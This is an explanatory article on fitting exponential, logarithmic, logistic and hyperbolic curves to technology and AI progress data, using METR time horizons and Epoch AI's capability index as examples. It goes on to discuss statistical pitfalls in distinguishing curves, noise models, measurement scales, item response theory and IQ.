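# Logarithmic and exponential fits to intelligence and technological progress data

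## Curves, axes and the data series

Technology forecasters often fit a curve to past measurements, such as the number of transistors on a chip or an AI system's test scores, and extend it past the last point. Two especially common families of curve are exponentials, in which growth compounds, and logarithms, in which growth keeps slowing. The choice between them can determine whether a ten-year forecast describes a transformed world or one much like today's, yet several curves often fit the same few points. Intelligence is even harder to forecast this way because it has no agreed unit, and the shape of a curve depends on the units of its vertical axis.

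Progress in the same AI models can appear as a straight line or a steepening curve, depending on what the vertical axis measures. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Plotted in minutes, the time horizon curves upward ever more steeply. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts its doubling time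 at about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

| Model | Released | ECI (Epoch AI) | Time horizon in minutes (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 |

On a linear axis tall enough to show Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4's time horizon sits about 1% of the way up the chart. On the index, the same two models are 24 points apart, and both score well over 100. The two columns still hold much the same information. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 61-fold, or just under six doublings, while the index rose 23.8 points, so each doubling went with about four points. The match is loose for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 tie on the index, but METR's horizon estimate is 50% longer for Opus. That gap may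 be noise, because the error ranges are wide (117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 for Opus).

Whether AI is advancing steadily or explosively seems to depend on which of two closely related numbers is plotted. The shape of either curve may reflect AI itself or the choice of measure. If the measure is partly responsible, it is unclear what a forecaster can still learn by extending the curve.

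### Six curves

In the formulas below, y is the measure of progress, t is time, e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The other letters are constants whose values come from the fit.

| Curve | Formula | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Progress adds the same amount every year. |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(bt) | Progress multiplies by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant. |
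| Logarithmic | y = a + b·ln(t) | Growth never stops, but each further step of the same size takes a fixed multiple of the time elapsed so far. |
| Power law | y = a·t^p | Every doubling of the elapsed time multiplies y by 2^p, so growth in percentage terms keeps falling. |
| Logistic (S-curve) | y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))) | Growth starts out almost exponential, passes an inflection point at date m, where y is half of K, and levels off at the ceiling K. |
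| Hyperbolic | y = a / (t₀ − t) | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y reaches infinity at the date t₀. |

If a measure is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 1, all six curves can pass through both points, but their values for year 2 differ. A logarithmic curve with time counted from one year before the first measurement gives about 2.6, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 3 gives about 2.7. The straight line gives 3, a power law with time counted from two years before the first measurement gives 3.3, and the exponential gives 4. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity by year 2.

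The shape of a logarithmic curve or a power law depends on the date from which time is measured. With an exponential, changing that date only changes the constant a, which is convenient because "AI progress" has no clear starting year.

Forecasters also use variants. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidates to AI data, including a quadratic, a straight line with one bend, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Its power law, exponential and hyperbolic curves all include an added constant, as in y = a + b·e^(ct), so that growth can start from a level other than zero. Growth is called superexponential if its doubling time shrinks, and the hyperbolic curve is the extreme case.

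### Three meanings of "logarithmic"

The word "logarithmic" causes much confusion in arguments about progress because people apply it to three different things, including exponential growth.

A logarithmic curve describes growth that slows over time. If y = a + b·ln(t), y grows as much between years 10 and 20 as between years 1 and 2, and the next increase of that size takes until year 40.

A logarithmic return on resources has something other than time inside the logarithm: y = a + b·ln(R), where R might be computing power, money or the number of researchers. Each tenfold increase in R buys the same gain, so returns diminish steeply. What happens over time depends on how R itself grows. Suppose that it grows exponentially, R = R₀·e^(gt). Then ln(R) = ln(R₀) + gt, and

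y = a + b·ln(R₀) + bg·t,

which is a straight line in time. Steady progress and steeply diminishing returns are therefore compatible, and someone who looks only at the straight line will not notice that the bill is compounding. Should R start to grow by a fixed amount a year instead, y would slow down into a logarithmic curve in time. The measure matters here too. If y is the logarithm of the time horizon, a logarithmic return on computing power for y is a power law for the horizon itself.

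On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100, and exponential growth appears as a straight line even though it has not slowed. This makes changes in the growth rate easier to see. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip plots METR's data on both kinds of axis. The points turn onto a steeper line during 2024 on the logarithmic axis, but this is hard to make out on the ordinary one. Equal ratios need not be equally hard to achieve, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

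The name of a curve depends on what is plotted, so a claim that progress is linear or logarithmic can't be interpreted without knowing what is on both axes. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting, so its "linear" trend is exponential growth in minutes, and its "exponential" candidate is a double exponential, an exponential of an exponential. It also has a "log-augmented" line, y = a + t(b + c·ln(t)), which speeds up over time despite the logarithm in its name.

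### Fitting an exponential

The usual method turns the exponential into a straight line. Taking the natural logarithm of every measurement changes y = a·e^(bt) into ln(y) = ln(a) + bt. The forecaster then fits a line by least squares, which means choosing the intercept and slope that make the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. With bars for averages, the slope is

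b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(ln yᵢ − mean of ln y) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

and the doubling time is ln(2)/b, or about 0.693 divided by the slope.

An exponential fit to the time horizons of the five models listed earlier, using their exact release dates, has a slope of 0.0046 per day and a doubling time of 151 days. This is close to the 131 days that METR gets from a larger set of models released since 2023. Without GPT-4, which stands alone at the left of the chart, the doubling time drops to 120 days. METR's estimate also depends on the period covered. It is 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

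A doubling time of T months corresponds to a growth factor of 2^(12/T) a year. Seven months gives 2^1.71, or about 3.3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from that update, which gives 2^3.33, or about 10 a year. The two doubling times differ by a factor of about two, but the gap between the horizons they predict grows over time. After three years, a one-hour horizon becomes 35 hours at the slower rate, a little under a working week, and 1,024 hours at the faster one, about half a working year. Rounding also affects the yearly factor, which is 3.6 instead of 3.3 when calculated from the 196 days (about six and a half months) that METR rounds to seven months.

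Least squares on logarithms also measures misses as proportions, so a point 30% below the line counts the same at four minutes as at four hundred. Without the logarithms, the largest and latest readings dominate the fit, and the results can be absurd. For example, a least-squares straight line through the five horizons in plain minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of minus 32 minutes.

The slope is also unaffected by some errors that change the level. If every horizon is too long by the same factor k, then ln(ky) = ln(k) + ln(y), so the whole line moves up and its slope doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.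 At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which the trend reaches any given horizon by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length does change the slope. For example, the people who set the human times on the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those on the easy ones, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out with the available data.

### Judging a fit

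A residual is the gap between a measurement and the fitted curve. In the five-model example, the fitted value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 87 minutes and the measured value is 60. Residuals that scatter at random suggest noise, while long runs on one side of the curve suggest that the curve has the wrong shape. A straight line fitted across an upward bend runs too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Both AI series have such bends. Epoch AI dates a 90% speed-up in its index to April 2024 and a 40% speed-up in the time horizon to October 2024.

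R-squared summarizes the residuals as the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. It is a weak test of a curve's shape because almost any rising curve gets a high R-squared on almost any steadily rising series. The exponential through the five horizons has an R-squared of 0.99 (computed on the logarithms) and a straight line through the same models' ECI scores has 0.97, but these values don't show which measure is more trustworthy.

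Adding a constant to a formula improves its best fit to past data or leaves it unchanged, even when the constant only fits noise. Two common scores therefore penalize each fitted constant. The Akaike information criterion is AIC = 2k − 2·ln(L) and the Bayesian information criterion is BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L), where k is the number of fitted constants, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. BIC penalizes an extra constant more than AIC does when there are eight or more data points.

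Cross-validation tests a curve's forecasting ability more directly, because it fits the curve to part of the data and scores it on the rest. For a time series, this means making repeated hindcasts, which are forecasts made from only the early part of a past series. Epoch AI starts with a small set of early models, fits each candidate curve, measures its errors on later releases, then adds one observation and repeats. Its main measure is the error over the six months after the cut-off. A flexible curve that fits the noise in the early points tends to do badly on this test. With a couple of dozen models, though, there are few separate later periods to test on, so a curve can score best by luck.

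### The series

The evidence on exponential and logarithmic fits comes from several kinds of data. The longest clean records track the price or performance of a single technology year by year. Brain sizes, dates of major inventions and estimates of world output go back much further, but they are sparse and their early values are partly guesswork. Other series plot progress against inputs, such as computing power or research effort, rather than time. For AI, the measures include raw benchmark scores, which have to flatten because they cannot exceed 100%, as well as the time horizon and composite indices such as the ECI. Old forecasts form another series, which can be checked against what happened.

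Most of the AI series leave out most models. METR and Epoch AI normally fit only the frontier, the models that beat every earlier release on a given measure. A frontier can only rise, and its number of points depends on how companies space their releases. Epoch AI therefore repeats its fits on daily values interpolated between successive record-holders, so that a burst of small releases is not mistaken for faster progress.

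## When a short series cannot tell one curve from another

Most progress series are short, and any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. A Taylor expansion, which rewrites a curve near a chosen date as a sum of powers of the time since that date, shows how little separates an exponential from a logarithmic curve there. Let h be the time since the date t₀, and y₀ the curve's value at t₀. The exponential y = a·e^(bt) becomes

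y = y₀ + (b·y₀)·h + (b²·y₀/2)·h² + …

and the logarithmic curve y = a + b·ln(t) becomes

y = y₀ + (b/t₀)·h − (b/(2t₀²))·h² + …

Exponential and logarithmic curves each start with a level and a slope, and a fit can adjust both to match the data. The curves first differ in the h² term, where h is the distance from the start of the window. This term bends the exponential upward and the logarithmic curve downward. Halving the window halves the rise but quarters the bend, so noise hides the bend first.

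Suppose a measure rises from 100 to 120 in ten years. The table shows three curves that pass through both readings. For the logarithmic curve, time zero is 50 years before the first reading.

| Year | Exponential | Straight line | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 109.5 | 110 | 110.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | 124.5 | 124 | 123.6 |
| 20 | 144 | 140 | 137 |
| 50 | 249 | 200 | 176 |
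| 100 | 619 | 300 | 221 |

The curves never differ by more than about one point within the ten years, but after a century the exponential curve is nearly three times as high as the logarithmic one.

### How many points it takes

The size of the bend depends on how many times over the measure has grown. Take an exponential that starts at 1 and ends at r. It grows by a factor of √r in each half of the window, so it passes through √r at the midpoint, where the straight line joining its ends passes through (1 + r)/2. The gap between them is (√r − 1)²/2 and the total rise is r − 1, which equals (√r − 1)(√r + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

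gap / rise = (√r − 1) / (2(√r + 1)).

A logarithmic curve bows above its own straight line by almost the same share when elapsed time, rather than the measure, grows by the factor r.

To see how many readings would reveal such a gap, treat the bend as a parabola and put time on a scale u that runs from −1 to 1. The curve is then a straight line plus g·u², where g is the midpoint gap. If n evenly spaced readings have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the least-squares estimate of g has a standard error of σ·√(45/(4n)), because u² has a variance of 4/45 over that range. The test statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, on average (2g/σ)·√(n/45). Setting this equal to 2, the usual threshold for calling a result significant, gives

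n ≈ 45·(σ/g)².

| Growth over the window (r) | Midpoint gap, share of rise | Points needed, noise 5% of rise | Points needed, noise 10% of rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3% | 220 | 870 |
| 1.5 | 5.1% | 44 | 180 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 15 | 61 |
| 4 | 17% | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 26% | too few for the formula | 7 |

These numbers are optimistic. An expected test statistic of 2 gives only an even chance of clearing the threshold, and an 80% chance takes about twice as many points. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and have constant variance, and that a parabola describes the bend well, which it doesn't at large r. With fewer than about ten points, the formula is only a rough guide, because fitting a parabola's three constants leaves little data for estimating the noise.

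The calculation also assumes a pure exponential, which grows from zero. Adding a constant, as Epoch AI does with y = a + b·e^(ct), lets the curve be as close to straight as needed to fit the data, since a straight line is its limit as c approaches zero. However much straight-looking data there is, it can only put an upper limit on how fast such a curve bends, not rule the curve out.

The two AI measures are at opposite ends of the table. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by a factor of 1.19 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so data from a couple of dozen models could hardly distinguish a straight line from a pure exponential. The time horizon, measured in minutes, rose 61-fold, which rules out a straight line.

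Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to separate for the same reason. If a hyperbolic curve and an exponential start and end at the same points, the hyperbolic curve falls at most about 6% below the exponential over a single doubling, but up to 46% below it over a tenfold increase. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which models AI research that speeds itself up, lists questions that the standard hyperbolic equation leaves open, including how early an observer could tell the two apart.

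### Ceilings and turning points

A logistic curve is even harder to determine, because its ceiling, K, barely affects early data. The curve y = K/(1 + e^(−b(t − m))) at first closely follows the exponential K·e^(b(t − m)), and the ratio of the logistic to the exponential is exactly 1 − y/K. The logistic is therefore 1% below the exponential when it has reached 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it has reached 10%.

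Suppose the latest reading is 1, give or take 10%. Logistic curves with ceilings of 10 and 1,000 would differ by about 10% at that point, which is within the error of a single reading, and a slightly slower exponential would account for most of that difference. Yet the inflection point is about three doubling times away if the ceiling is 10 and about ten if it is 1,000. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to the time horizon, because tiny changes in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

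In principle, three perfect readings fix all three constants of a logistic curve, but *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows why this helps little when the growth might follow a different S-curve. A logistic curve grows at the rate b·(1 − y/K)·y, so its proportional growth slows steadily as y rises toward the ceiling K. Other S-curves slow differently. If proportional growth stays constant until y reaches half the ceiling, the curve is exactly exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many noise-free readings below it contain no information about K. Fitting a logistic curve to those readings would still produce an estimate of K, but the estimate would come from the choice of formula rather than from the data.

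The errors are also biased. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly refitted a logistic curve during a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling similarly tend towards twice the current level. A forecast that a slowdown is about to begin is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown. This applies to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), whose S-curve fit to AI time horizons puts the next inflection point "in the near future".

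Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted logistic curves to about 35,000 simulated data sets to measure the likely error in the fitted ceiling. They varied the error on the points and the length of the historical period. When the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same 20% figure but with 95% confidence and 40,000 fits, and doesn't explain the differences.

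Even the weaker version is a best case, since the simulated data came from S-curves. It is also hard to apply, because a forecaster can't know that the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. If early fits drift towards a ceiling of twice the current level, they will tend to place the latest data near the halfway mark wherever the true halfway mark is. Modis, who by then had made at least 15,000 fits to historical series, agrees that fitting programs lean towards low ceilings. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the points and keep the highest ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates, made with that correction, was still 18% too low ten years later, though this was within the error he expected.

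Epidemics provide a hard test because the data arrive daily and the turning point comes within weeks. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, used Spain's official COVID-19 counts up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into a strict lockdown. Their model divided the population into susceptible, confined, infected, and recovered or dead people. They worked out the range of parameter values compatible with the counts, rather than a single best fit. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range ran from an epidemic that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially at a slower rate. It gave a 26% chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force.

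Cases peaked around 18 April, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, since Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues provide better evidence by replacing the real counts with complete, noise-free ones generated by the model itself. They chose parameters under which confinement would never halt the spread, yet the data from the growing phase alone were compatible with a wide range of outcomes, including a 3% chance of control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow that range. A visible slowdown was not conclusive either, because growth in this model can slow for a while as it passes from one exponential to another.

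Turning points are much easier to identify in hindsight. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect the turning points only five to ten days after they had happened. For the second wave, which had its turning point on 24 May, a fit to data up to 25 May put the final total at 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. By early June the estimate had settled at just under 250, slightly above that range.

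### High R-squared, few independent readings

R-squared may not reflect any of this uncertainty, because most of the variation in a trending series is the trend. A straight line fitted to a noise-free exponential that doubles over the window has an R-squared of 0.992. If the exponential rises tenfold, R-squared is still 0.92, although the line is plainly the wrong shape.

A trend line can fit a series fairly well even when no trend exists. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so chance movements accumulate. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a straight line in time fitted to a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall has an R-squared of about 0.44, however long the series is. Conventional tests on such series tend to find a trend that isn't there.

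Regressing one such series on another causes the same problem. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long, and tested for a relationship at the 5% level. About 5 of 100 simulations should have shown a significant relationship, but 76 did. They calculated that the test statistic would have to exceed about 11, instead of the usual 2, to count as significant. More data doesn't help, because the test statistic grows without limit as unrelated random walks get longer, according to a textbook chapter from Reed College. This matters for any chart of progress against computing power or research spending, because both series rise for separate reasons.

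The underlying problem is autocorrelation, which means that neighbouring errors resemble each other. If a series is above its trend this year and is likely to be above it next year too, next year's reading repeats much of what this year's already showed. Granger and Newbold point out that in a very smooth series of 20 values, a 21st adds very little. For a long series in which successive errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of readings is roughly

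n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the effective number of readings is a third of the nominal number, and at ρ = 0.8 it is a ninth. The 15 points needed to detect the bend in a doubling become 45 or 135, and the 220 for a 20% rise become 660 or about 2,000. Collecting readings more often doesn't solve the problem, because readings closer together in time are more alike. For example, the daily values that Epoch AI interpolates between record-holders lengthen the series but add no new measurements, so a significance test that counted each day as a separate reading would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

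Granger and Newbold recommend also fitting the changes from one period to the next, known as first differences. Their most striking example is a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock from 1947 to 1962. The R-squared (adjusted for the number of constants) was 0.99 for the levels but −0.03 for the yearly changes.

First differences suit growth curves well because the yearly change in ln(y) is the growth rate, which is constant for an exponential, rises for superexponential growth and falls for a logarithmic curve. Plotting the growth rate year by year removes the trend, which can make a poor fit look good. But if the noise comes from measurement error instead of accumulated shocks, subtracting one noisy reading from another makes the series noisier. Granger and Newbold suggest modelling both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, which seems sensible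 when it isn't clear which sort of noise is present.

### Raw values, logged values and the noise

Choosing whether to fit y or ln(y) also means making an assumption about the noise. Least squares on raw values suits additive noise, y = f(t) + ε, where the typical error is the same number of units at any level. On logged values, it suits multiplicative noise, y = f(t)·e^ε, where the typical error is the same percentage. *Local Quasi-Exponential Growth Models* (2025) notes that estimates from the two versions agree when the sample is large enough. In a short series, the two versions can even rank the curves differently.

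Suppose seven yearly readings are 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 20 and 23. A straight line fits the raw values better than an exponential does, with a sum of squared errors of 21.7 against 30.4. On logged values, the exponential fits better, with 0.33 against 0.83. This is because the raw fit depends mostly on the recent readings, which rise fairly steadily, while the logged fit gives equal weight to the early ones, which double every year. Four years after the last reading, the straight line fitted to raw values reaches 39 and the exponential fitted to logged values reaches 296. Both forecasts may be wrong, because the readings bend like an S-curve.

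Xiao, White and colleagues (2011), in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, compared the two methods for fitting power laws in biology, such as the relation between an animal's weight and its metabolic rate. In simulations, the method that matched the noise nearly always estimated the exponent better. With the wrong method, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value as little as 20% of the time. They also examined 471 published data sets. Multiplicative noise fitted better in 68.6% of them and additive noise in 16.6%, while neither was clearly better in the remaining 14.8%.

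The choice between fitting logged and raw data can decide a scientific dispute. Theory predicts that mammals' metabolic rate rises with body mass to the power 0.75. Fitting the logged data gives an exponent of 0.74 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.76). Fitting the same data raw gives 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94), which would refute the theory. Xiao and colleagues found overwhelming support for multiplicative noise in these data, and so for the lower exponent.

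They compared the noise models with a version of the AIC adjusted for small samples. A raw fit's likelihood is for y and a logged fit's is for ln(y), so the forecaster has to convert the logged fit's likelihood to the raw scale, by dividing each reading's term by y, before comparing their AIC scores. Comparing only raw-scale errors would favour the raw fit, which minimizes those errors. *Metropolitan-scale COVID-19 outbreaks* (2020), for example, reports slightly smaller errors and a higher R-squared from raw fits to city case counts, but these scores are weak evidence about the noise if they are on the raw scale.

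Packard (2024), in *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry*, objects to taking logarithms at all. He would fit several curves to the raw data, each with different assumptions about the noise, and select the best. His approach resembles that of Xiao and colleagues in treating the noise as part of the model. But a short series may also contain too little data to identify the type of noise. Even when Xiao and colleagues set the noise themselves in simulations, the test often picked the wrong type or was inconclusive.

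Knowing how the measurements arose can help in choosing a fitting method. For example, the error range for GPT-5's time horizon runs from about half the estimate to a little over double. This range is roughly symmetrical on a log scale but not in minutes, so fitting the logarithm of the time horizon is the natural choice. Converting that fit back into minutes gives the median forecast. The mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the natural log of the time horizon. When σ is 0.5, the mean is about 13% higher than the median.

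### What narrows the choice

Measuring over a longer period helps far more than measuring more often. In the example that rose from 100 to 120, with noise of one point, detecting the bend took about 220 readings. If the same exponential continued to 144 over a second decade, with the same noise, about 11 readings spread over the 20 years would be enough. This is because the bend grows roughly with the square of the length of the series, and the number of readings needed falls with the square of the bend.

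Researchers can also extend a series by adding earlier data. Kwa and colleagues first measured models released in 2023 and 2024, whose time horizons spanned only five doublings. They got a doubling time of about six months, or three months from the 2024 models alone. They then wrote tasks that take people a few seconds, so they could add models going back to GPT-2 in 2019.

Halving the noise cuts the number of points needed by three-quarters. Repeating a measurement reduces only the errors that vary between repetitions. Running a model ten times on the same flawed test makes the average score more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by the flaw.

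Held-out data help only if the held-out period is long enough for the curves to separate. Two years after the end of the example series, the exponential and the straight line differ by half a point, so whichever did better in a hindcast over those two years would mostly be a matter of luck. After ten years, they differ by four points, which is four times the noise.

Knowing the mechanism can help estimate when growth will stop, even if early data cannot. In the simplest model, an epidemic stops growing once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the average number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is between 2 and 4, that threshold is between half and three-quarters of the population, a far narrower range than an early curve fit could justify. However, the model assumes that everyone mixes at random, and R₀ is uncertain early on.

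Knowing the growth rate of a logistic curve does little to improve estimates of its ceiling from a few early readings. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They take this as a clear gain, but the spread of the estimates also rose, from 0.14 to 0.19, so the typical error barely changed. The analysis also assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so its average estimate was already correct before it used any data.

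The mechanism also has to stay the same as growth continues. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If the wider public decides what to buy in a different way, sales to enthusiasts contain no information about where total sales will level off, no matter how many months of data the forecaster has.

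## What kind of scale a growth curve needs

A longer or less noisy series helps a forecaster choose between curves only if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful. Suppose four systems, released a year apart, score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a test. The scores grow exponentially. Their base-2 logarithms, 0, 1, 2 and 3, grow linearly. Adding 1 to each logarithm and taking the base-2 logarithm again gives a logarithmic curve.

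| Year | Score | log₂ of score | log₂(1 + previous column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 3.46 |

All three columns rank the systems in the same order, so any column can be turned into any other by an order-preserving transformation, which may change the size of the gaps between systems but not their ranking. If the test shows only which system is better, the data give no reason to prefer one column over the others.

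The choice of scale still affects forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects next year's step to equal this year's. Using the first column, the forecast for year 4 is a score of 12. Using the second, it is 4, which is 16 on the original scale, and using the third, it is 2.42, which is about 20 on the original scale.

### What each type of scale allows

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information. On a nominal scale, numbers only identify things, like the numbers on football shirts. The other three types can all record progress.

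| Scale | Permitted relabelling | Example | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving transformation | Hardness of minerals | "Better" |
| Interval | Change of unit and zero, y → ay + b | Celsius, calendar dates | Also "a bigger step" and "progress is linear" |
| Ratio | Change of unit only, y → ay | Length, duration, Kelvin | Also "twice as good" and "growing 10% a year" |

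"Twice as much" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. A temperature rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the Celsius reading, but the same rise is 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68) and 3.5% on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero.

Exponential growth in the strict sense, by a constant factor in each period, therefore needs a ratio scale. An interval scale supports only the weaker claim that the gains grow by a constant factor. If the zero moves so that yearly values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 101, 102, 104 and 108, the values no longer grow by a constant factor, but the gains are still 1, 2 and 4, each double the last. An exponential with an added constant, y = c + a·e^(bt), keeps its shape and its value of b under any change of unit or zero. Straight lines and logarithmic curves also keep their shapes. On an ordinal scale, the shape of a curve has no meaning, and a series shows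 only whether the measure rose, fell or stayed the same.

Averages are also unreliable on an ordinal scale. Suppose one system scores 1 and 8 on two tests and another scores 4 on both. The first has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. If we take base-2 logarithms of the scores, the averages become 1.5 and 2, so the second system has the higher average. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal and thought that, strictly, averages should not be used with them, though he conceded that using them often gave fruitful results.

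Many statisticians dislike Stevens's typology. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use as a guide in statistical software and argue that it ignores decades of developments in data analysis. But a growth curve that changes shape when someone relabels the scores is a problem even for a forecaster who rejects Stevens's rules about permitted calculations.

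### From right and wrong answers to a scale

Item response theory (IRT) tries to get more than a ranking out of a test. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability on each question:

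P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Fitting starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question. For any trial set of abilities and difficulties, the formula gives the probability of every answer in the table. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole table, assuming each person's answers are related only through their ability. Software then adjusts the abilities and difficulties to maximize this likelihood.

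The analyst still has to choose a zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's index comes from a model of this form, so its zero and unit are also arbitrary.

Chess ratings use almost the same mathematics. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength s, and player A beats player B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). An Elo rating R is a logarithm of that strength, with s = 10^(R/400), so that

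P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The Elo formula is the Rasch formula in different units, with an opponent in place of a question. A gain of 120 Elo points doubles a player's Bradley–Terry strength, so a player who gains 120 points every year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength.

The Rasch model can also take either form. If A = e^θ and B = e^b, the formula becomes P = A/(A + B). When a pupil's θ rises linearly by 0.5 a year, A grows exponentially by 65% a year, and so do the odds of success on every question. Both forms give the same probability for every answer, so test results can't show whether the pupil's growth is really linear or exponential.

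Within either form, the spacing of abilities depends on the link function, the curve that converts ability minus difficulty into a probability. Suppose a system scores 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the same test in successive years. The table shows its ability under four S-shaped link functions, each scaled so that the gain from 50% to 73% equals 1.

| Link function | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
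|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (as in IRT above) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Complementary log-log (approaches 100% quickly) | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Log-log (approaches 100% slowly) | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The same scores can thus show steady, slowing or accelerating progress, depending on the link function. Using many questions of overlapping difficulty narrows the choice, because a badly chosen link function will predict some answers poorly. But this check relies on every question having a curve of the same basic shape. In the two-parameter model, lower discriminations for the questions in a stretched section of the scale can also mask the stretching. Nonparametric versions of IRT drop the fixed shape and assume only that abler people do better on every question and that the curves for different questions don't cross, but they give only a ranking.

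### IQ and the Flynn effect

An IQ score is a rank converted to a bell curve. The test's publisher gives it to a large sample, ranks people within each age group and sets

IQ = 100 + 15·Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of the age group with lower scores and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone ahead of 50% of their age group gets 100, someone ahead of 84% gets 115 and someone ahead of 98% gets 130. The two 15-point gaps are equal because the publisher chose a bell curve. Measured in percentiles, they are 34 and 14.

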